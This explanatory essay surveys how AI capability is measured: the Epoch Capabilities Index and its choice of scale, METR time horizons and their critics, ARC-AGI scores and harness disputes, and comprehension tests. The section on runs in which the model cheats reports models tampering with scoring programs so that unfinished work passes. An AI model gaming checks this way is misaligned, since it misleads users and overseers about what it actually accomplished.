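Epoch intends each point on the ECI to represent an equal gain in capability, but results from even a perfect selection of tests could not establish this, because the same results would fit other scales equally well.

Suppose a model gains one unit of *C* each year and takes a yearly test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Define a second scale, *K* = exp(*C*).

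| Year | *C* | *K* = exp(*C*) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 | 88% |

Progress is a straight line when plotted as *C* and an exponential curve when plotted as *K*, with a gain in the last year 20 times that in the first. Progress slows when plotted as the square root of *C*, from a gain of 1 in the first year to 0.27 in the fourth. The ranking is the same on all three scales.

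So are the predicted scores, provided the formula is rewritten to match. If the test's difficulty on the second scale is *H* = exp(*D*), the formula for a slope of 1 becomes

P(success) = *K*/(*K* + *H*)

In year 3 this gives 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 73%, exactly as before. More test results would not help distinguish the two versions, since every possible result fits both equally well.

One argument for preferring *C* is that equal steps would have a definite meaning if every test had the same slope, because a one-unit gain would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every test. Chess ratings have this property. But the benchmarks in the ECI have different slopes, so a one-unit gain changes the odds more on some tests than on others. Even if the slopes were equal, the scale would measure the odds of passing tests, and passing programming tests is only part of being a good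 programmer. This is less of a problem for chess ratings, because winning games is most of what people mean by being good at chess.

This matters most for claims about speed, such as the estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled. If *C* rises in a straight line, *K* accelerates, and neither description is more correct without a reason to prefer one scale.

Smoothly stretching the scale cannot create a sudden change of pace. If the growth of *C* doubles overnight, the growth of *K* doubles that night too, because the stretch multiplies the growth just before and just after the change by the same factor. So a sharp break in April 2024 could not come from the choice of units alone, though it could come from a change in the mix of tests. A gradual acceleration, by contrast, can disappear when the scale changes. Epoch's report found that several smoothly accelerating curves fit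 the data about as well as two straight lines with a break, so it isn't clear whether the change was sudden or gradual.

### What can still be compared

Many useful questions can be answered from the ranking alone. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind the leader. Given the uncertainty in its score, the lag could plausibly be anywhere from about three to seven months. Stretching the scale would not affect this lag, even though it would change the gap in points.

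Milestones don't need a scale. A model either has or has not solved one of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and people can argue about how important that result is without converting it into points.

Another option is to tie capability to a quantity with its own units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This is easier to interpret than index points, but the estimate is very imprecise, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. It also assumes that *C* rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, so it still depends partly on the choice of scale.

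METR uses human working time, an approach that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe as item response theory with an external anchor. They point out that the ECI gives up such an anchor to combine many more benchmarks, which makes its scores harder to interpret. In practice, the two approaches produce closely related results. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's task lengths.

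The anchor gives the numbers a meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

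### Profiles of abilities

Another response is to drop the single number and describe each of a system's abilities separately. Zhou and colleagues do this in a 2026 paper in *Nature* with a set of 18 scales called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, as well as knowledge of particular fields. Each scale has a written guide that describes what a task demands at each level, starting from zero.

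A language model uses the guides to assign each test question a level on every scale. For instance, a question about a rare drug interaction might demand a lot of medical knowledge but little reasoning. The researchers then measure how a system's success rate falls as the demands on one scale increase, and define the system's ability on that scale as the level at which its success rate reaches 50%. Repeating this for every scale produces a profile of 18 abilities.

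The same levels show what a benchmark tests. For example, a "reasoning" benchmark's profile shows whether most of its questions demand specialised knowledge. The written guides define the levels, so adding a stronger model to the data does not change a question's difficulty, whereas in the ECI it can.

Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a program to predict from a question's demand levels whether a given model would answer it correctly. It did better than programs that used the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks outside its training data. Predicting results on new tasks is a harder test than matching known scores, and is closer to what someone needs to know before giving a model a new job. The weak point is the annotation, because a language model that misjudges what a question demands will distort both the profiles and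 the predictions.

Profiles can also define AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this in ten areas based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies many IQ tests. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing, speed and the storage of long-term memories, and each is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

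The totals also have the problem of units, since equal weights are a choice and 57% does not mean that 57% of the work is done. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, yet it could not remember the next day what a colleague had taught it. GPT-5 scored close to zero in long-term memory. The profile shows this weakness directly, whereas on the ECI a model can make up for it with better results in mathematics and code.

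## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time the model itself takes doesn't affect its horizon.

### From timed attempts to a curve

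The tasks behind the well-known chart are software jobs with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. In a longer example from Lee, programmers take about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

METR times software engineers as they attempt each task, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so two successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the 228 tasks METR was using until the autumn of 2026, report that METR had no valid times for 29% of them, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR used an expert's figure.

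Each AI model then gets the same instructions and attempts the tasks without help, usually several times each. The scoring program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = *A* − *B* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 at a 50% chance of success and 1.39 at 80%, where the odds are four to one. *A* is higher for more capable models, and *B* is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles. This is the formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

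Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and *B* is 0.7. The log-odds must be 0 at 60 minutes, so *A* = 0.7 × log₂(60), or 4.13. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which 4.13 − 0.7 log₂(*t*) equals 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. This gives log₂(*t*) = 3.9, so *t* is about 15 minutes. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore halves the horizon about twice, since 1.39/0.7 is almost exactly 2. Raising it from 50% to 99% would halve the horizon about six and a half times, to 38 seconds.

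To keep large families of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families, and the number of families is a better guide to how much independent evidence there is than the number of tasks.

### What a 50% success rate means

A 50% horizon of one hour is closer to "the model can do about half of the one-hour tasks" than to "the model has a 50% chance on each one-hour task", because a model tends to solve a particular task almost every time or almost never. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a given task agree in 83% of cases. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, they would all agree in about 60%.

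This changes Marcus's objection about reliability but doesn't remove it. Failures that depend on the task are easier to live with than random ones, provided users can learn which tasks to avoid. But trying again after a failure helps less than it would if each attempt were an independent coin toss, and someone with an unfamiliar task may not know whether it is one the AI usually completes.

Marcus would prefer results at 80%, 95% or 99% success. METR publishes time horizons at 80%, and they are much shorter than those at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The article concludes that Opus 4.5 mainly does better on longer tasks.

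The gap may instead come from error in estimating the slope. A ratio of almost 11 between the two horizons implies a *B* of about 0.4, an unusually flat curve, and slopes are hard to estimate for one model at a time. METR's Alexander Barry tried giving every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian tested this version on tasks left out of the fitting, and it predicted results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. So at least some of the differences in slope between models are probably noise.

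If all models do share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the 80% chart adds no separate evidence about trends in reliability. Flaws in the tasks make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If the scoring program rejects correct work on 2% of tasks, even a model that solves every task scores only 98%.

### From two seconds to a working week

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025. METR (2026) says their task suite combines two existing collections with a new set of short tasks, which together cover skills needed for research or software engineering. The oldest model in the comparison, GPT-2 (2019), had a horizon of about two seconds. Lee gives these values for later models.

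| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. The second figure is very uncertain because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end gives a doubling time of 4.8 months and the high end gives 2.1 months. Even doubling every 4.8 months is faster than the pace before o1, but two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend.

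The next leader was Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus puts its 50% horizon at up to 16 hours, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. The ratio between the two is four, as in the worked example.

METR had by then changed the test once, releasing Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The new version has more tasks and runs them on Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. It left out the rest because some were no longer publicly available, some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

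METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses an additional set of tasks called TH2. Newsroom America reports that METR expects these tasks to take people far longer than the original ones, and that some are more open-ended. The widely reported task length of a working week comes from this update, as does the doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with about four months in the older chart.

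Kinniment and colleagues also report an index called the MCI, which has its own statistical model. An index can be useful at this point because, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it can work without data on how long tasks take humans.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to METR's new figure. The agreement is some evidence that METR's estimate of a working week isn't an accident of its new tasks. It is weaker evidence than a second measurement would be, because Todd had to assume that the old relation between index points and hours still held.

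### Why the versions do not form one line

A time horizon is always relative to a particular set of tasks. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed what it was estimating, and it accepted this change in order to have a better task suite.

Changing the tasks can change a model's measured horizon even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves half of the eight-hour tasks in an old suite and 65% of those in a new one, because the new tasks happen to suit it better. With *B* at 0.7, its horizon rises from 8 hours to nearly 15. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that increase equals about three months of progress.

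A doubling time is meaningful only if every model behind it attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, and a trend line that reaches back to GPT-2 cannot meet that standard. Combining published figures can also mislead. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February on the old tasks, and the November figure is about 40 hours. Together they imply 1.7 doublings in about nine months, or one every five months, which is slower than one every 3.6 months. The apparent slowdown may not be real, because the tasks differ and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to allow anything from three doublings to a decline.

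The chart also leaves out some releases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff time is limited, so some models wait for a measurement and others never get one. The page links to the raw data and analysis code, so outsiders have been able to test many of the objections below.

### Too few long tasks

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and the longest in the expanded suite took about 30 hours.

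METR's Joel Becker told Lee that the results had become so fragile that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours, as he remembered it, to 8 hours or to 20. His colleague David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours, which is within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

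Marcus correctly points out that a suite with too few long tasks to measure a model's 50% horizon can still measure its 80% horizon. By the formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has one of about four hours at 80%, and METR has more tasks of around that length. The 80% values are therefore probably better for comparing the newest models on the old suite, despite the doubts about slopes.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take such work, because they would have to leave their jobs for weeks. METR therefore has a strong incentive to estimate the lengths of its longest tasks rather than time them, and estimates are already one of the weaker parts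 of the method.

### Runs in which the model cheats

With so few long tasks, a model's time horizon also depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheats, for example by tampering with the scoring program so that unfinished work passes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has three time horizons, one for each way of scoring these runs.

Suppose a model makes ten runs at eight-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cases of cheating that the scoring program accepted as successes. If the testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%. If they drop the cheating runs, it is four out of seven, or 57%. If they accept the program's scores, it is 70%. With *B* at 0.7 and no other data, the corresponding 50% horizons are about 5, 11 and 19 hours.

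Which of these values to use depends on the purpose. A user who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone trying to find the limit of a model's abilities may prefer to exclude runs where it cheated, since it might have been able to do those tasks honestly. But excluding them overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy a scoring program. A trend line should use the same rule for every model, but its slope can still change if newer models cheat more often than older ones.

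### Doubtful human times

Witkin accuses METR of estimating how long tasks take from a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR's formula also treats each task's length as exactly known, whether four people finished the task or none did.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a blogger who has published the code, carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase makes sense because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task is longer than the successful attempts suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

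The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are half what they should be, every model's horizon is too, and the line on the chart shifts but keeps the same slope. So Witkin's complaint weakens the claim that "AI can do a week of work" more than the claim that "the length doubles every few months".

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this, but has asked METR for its data on who attempted which tasks. If those programmers were twice as fast as the people who timed the easy tasks, the long tasks would look half as long as they should. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. The opposite error is also possible, for instance if experts overestimate the length of tasks that nobody has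 timed.

### When a longer task is not a harder one

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption by replacing log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls. All 26 AI models in their data share the same curve, so its shape shows how human time relates to difficulty for AI in general.

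This is how they found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere the curve is close to a straight line. Two models, one just below the flat stretch and one just above it, are almost four doublings apart on METR's chart, though they succeed at nearly the same tasks.

A more flexible curve will always fit old data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks not used in the fitting. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a curve fitted to the other four. They tested two statistical models of their own this way, one of which also estimates how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Both did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest AI models,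 so the correction changes the estimates for older models more than those for the newest.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in horizons. Neither they nor METR use release dates to fit their curves, and the rise appears only when someone plots the estimated horizons against time.

They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and stretched the scale to fit METR's published horizons. The result matched those horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore work best as an ability score labeled in minutes and hours. The ranking and the general trend hold up well under that reading, but the literal claim about task length is less secure, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

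The data include no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and the straight-line trend may not continue past that point. If month-long projects are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, horizons could increase sharply after a modest improvement in models. Horizons could also stall while models keep improving, if the longer projects are much more difficult.

### Ord's constant failure rate

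The logistic curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain it. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a mechanism. Perhaps a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *T* as its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

A model with a horizon of *T* can achieve a success rate of at least 80% on tasks up to 0.32 *T* long, or 19 minutes if its horizon is one hour. The two formulas give nearly the same results for short tasks but diverge for long ones.

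| Task length | Logistic curve, *B* = 0.7 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Ord's idea offers a simple explanation for exponential growth. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so if developers cut the rate by the same percentage each month, the horizon will double at regular intervals. The idea also explains why long projects are hard, since a model must get through every hour without making a mistake it cannot repair.

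The formula fits some published horizons better than others. It predicts an 80% horizon of about five hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the reported four. For Claude Opus 4.5 it predicts 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27. A noisy slope may explain part of that gap. It is harder to explain why, in most sets of repeated runs, the model either always succeeds or always fails. If mistakes occurred at random at the same rate on every task, a model would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at tasks near its horizon.

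Ord's rule could still hold if half-lives differ between tasks. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 15 minutes for a given model and the other half had one of four hours, the model's average success rate would be 45% on one-hour tasks and 12.5% on eight-hour tasks. These rates are close to the logistic column, even though each kind of task follows Ord's rule exactly. So Ord may be right about the mechanism for individual tasks, but his formula with a single half-life probably underestimates a model's chances on tasks far beyond its horizon.

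### Other kinds of work

These findings may not apply beyond METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume for their analysis that the tasks are representative, but Witkin argues that they are not. METR itself lists another difference from real work, which is that mistakes are penalized in very few of its tasks. A programmer who deletes a customer's database can't undo the harm by trying again, but on most of METR's tasks a model can try something, see it fail and carry on.

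Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He has a good case for office work in general, but the chart is much stronger evidence than he allows about well-specified programming, where human time predicts AI success well. METR has responded by publishing the limitations itself and then adding longer and more open-ended tasks.

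Human time can also fail to measure how hard a task is for AI. When METR tried the method on questions about videos in 2025, it found that how long a question took people had little to do with whether AI could answer it, and it doubted that a time horizon made sense there. A question about a two-hour film takes a person two hours, but it might be easy for a model that can search the dialogue for one line.

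Matthias Mertens and colleagues reported a similar weakness in April 2026, using thousands of evaluations by workers across a broad range of labour-market tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian's summary, the time a task takes a human was a poor predictor of whether AI would complete it. Where the link is that weak, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can complete most shorter tasks. It may fail at a ten-minute job and succeed at one that takes a day. Naam's much lower figures from inside OpenAI and Google are another reason to adjust METR's numbers before applying them to other work.

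## Tests of learning and understanding proposed by critics

Several of AI's best-known critics object that most benchmarks don't distinguish a model that works each problem out from one that has practised on thousands like it. A high score shows skill, which developers can produce with enough training, but it doesn't show that the model could learn something new. Marcus, François Chollet (the engineer who created the ARC puzzles) and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have each proposed tests that should be harder to pass through practice alone.

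### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. With unlimited training or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system that is very good at any number of tasks and still can't handle an unfamiliar one. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. In simplified form,

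intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, and the knowledge they both began with is worth another 50 games. The denominators in Chollet's formula are then 100 and 5,050, so the first system is about 50 times as intelligent on this task. Nobody can do this calculation for a real model, because Chollet defines the quantities through the shortest computer program that would solve a problem, and no general method exists for finding it. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. The problems should be new and require little prior knowledge, and the tester should record how much experience each test-taker needs.

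The definition of intelligence as efficient learning also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### One puzzle and one game

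ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one public puzzle, the first grid is three squares wide and the second is nine. The rule is to replace every coloured square with a copy of the whole first grid and leave the rest black. For example, a plus sign made of five squares becomes a large plus sign made of five small ones.

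ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. The player is not told the rules or the goal. At each step, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

The game s5i5 has coloured parts that change length and a hub that turns, and a new player has to press things to see what moves. Later levels combine the mechanics a player has already discovered into harder puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reproduces notes that GPT-6 Astra made as it played. The model had worked out which squares act as controls, and wrote that the one at (49,18) rotates and the one at (59,11) operates part 14. On level 8 it recorded the position of the hub and the length of each part, then planned to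 extend part 8 to length 3, retract part 10 to 2, and then shorten part 8 to 1.

The scoring rewards players who learn from few actions. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the player's number of actions and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. In an example from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an AI that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. If a game had three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, a model that matched the baseline on the first, took twice as many actions on the second and failed the third would score (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0)/6, or 25%.

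People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but an ordinary person wouldn't score 100%, because players lose points for taking more actions than a human baseline. According to The Decoder, the baseline for each game at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize now describes it as the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

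If the scoring baseline did change, scores from March and September are not quite on the same scale. But even if the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, the change could raise a level's score at most fourfold, which would turn 0.5% into 2%.

### How quickly the scores rose

| Version | Early AI result | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Below 20% until 2024 | 98.5% |
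| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% in the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% at release | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", but each stayed hard for AI for less time than the one before.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2024 contest, which limited computing power, scored 55.5%. Strong entries trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering it, which is a small-scale version of the learning Chollet wanted to test. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, remained difficult for little more than a year. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%.

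*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the four leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on the benchmark at release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reached either 62.7% or 99.9% on 3 September.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Both of Astra's scores come from ARC Prize, and the difference lies in what the harness lets the model remember. A reasoning model generates private reasoning before each move and then writes a visible reply. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness kept the replies but deleted the reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the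 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize has since tested models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model itself writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features that the model's developer built for it.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
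| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning makes little difference when the model has memory. Without memory, Astra does worse at low reasoning effort than with no private reasoning. This is likely because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

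ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, and that a shared interface makes comparisons between companies fair. OpenAI objects that nobody uses its models that way. Chollet largely accepted the point in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer if the tester reports them and the cost.

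This distinction is sensible. The adapter gives Astra no information about the games, so 99.9% is the better evidence of its capability. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made the same comparison and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%.

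ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a purpose-built harness, with instructions written by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues developed a more general harness, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. They report 99% on the public games with Claude models that do far worse without the harness. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80, then kept the higher score.

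Later models from several companies have repeated Astra's result. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. These scores may depend on each company's own memory features, so they should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%.

### Marcus's tests of comprehension

Marcus wants to test understanding of stories and situations instead of abstract patterns. In 2014 he proposed that a machine should watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character did something. His later test applies this idea to a new Hollywood film. A film works well because ordinary people can follow it without training and because much of what matters goes unsaid. The questions must also be new, and the test must take place before reviews and plot summaries appear online.

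At the end of 2024, Marcus turned such ideas into ten public milestones for a bet with Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Besides following films and novels, the list includes writing biographies without inventing facts, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) said that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

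The items measure very different things. Almost no human could write a Pulitzer-worthy book, so failing to write one is weak evidence about ordinary understanding. Following a novel is a much better test of understanding, but a bad test of whether AI will transform science. One milestone, which is close to ARC-AGI-3, is learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solving original puzzles in it. Astra's results are real progress towards this, but the 135 grid games don't cover "almost any" game, because commercial games add moving images, quick reactions and stories.

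### Mitchell's case for altering the problem

Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study infants and animals. Infants and animals can't explain how they reached an answer, so these psychologists change one feature of the task at a time to rule out simpler explanations. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been reacting to people's unconscious movements.

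A language model may answer a test question correctly only because the question resembles something in its training data. Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested for this in 2024 with letter puzzles. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. They then used invented alphabets, where the same rule applies but knowing the usual order doesn't help. In an alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, if "xyl" becomes "xyk", then "lkw" should become "lkb". People did well on both kinds of puzzle, but the GPT models of the time did much worse with the invented alphabets.

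Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require precise counting through an unfamiliar list, which those models were bad at. GPT-4 performed about as well as people once it could write and run code. Changing a problem can therefore make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Testing people too only partly solves this, because different things are hard for people and models.

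A larger study from Apple in 2024 also lacked a human comparison. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. These changes made little difference to the strongest models' accuracy. In a separate test, they added a statement that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one question, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. Without a human comparison, it is hard to know how much of the drop to attribute to the models, since a schoolchild might also assume that a teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason.

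The newest such study, *DiG-bench* (2026), rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids, to test how much of their difficulty comes from seeing and spatial reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official games at release, cleared every level of all five. The copies are inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, Gemini could infer such rules from text, so it probably did badly on the originals for reasons other than an inability to learn.

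### Why LeCun and Marcus doubt present methods

LeCun and Marcus also have theories about what current systems lack. LeCun believes that intelligence requires a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the result of each possible action so that a system can compare plans before acting. He thinks a system has to learn this model mainly by watching and acting in the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text.

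He also argues that errors build up when a system produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that can't be corrected, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of avoiding such errors, and one of 10,000 has almost none. The mathematics is the same as in Ord's constant failure rate. But current models often correct their mistakes, and then errors don't build up in this way.

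The claim about the physical world has held up better. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. All nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse, but they had persistent trouble with grasping. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

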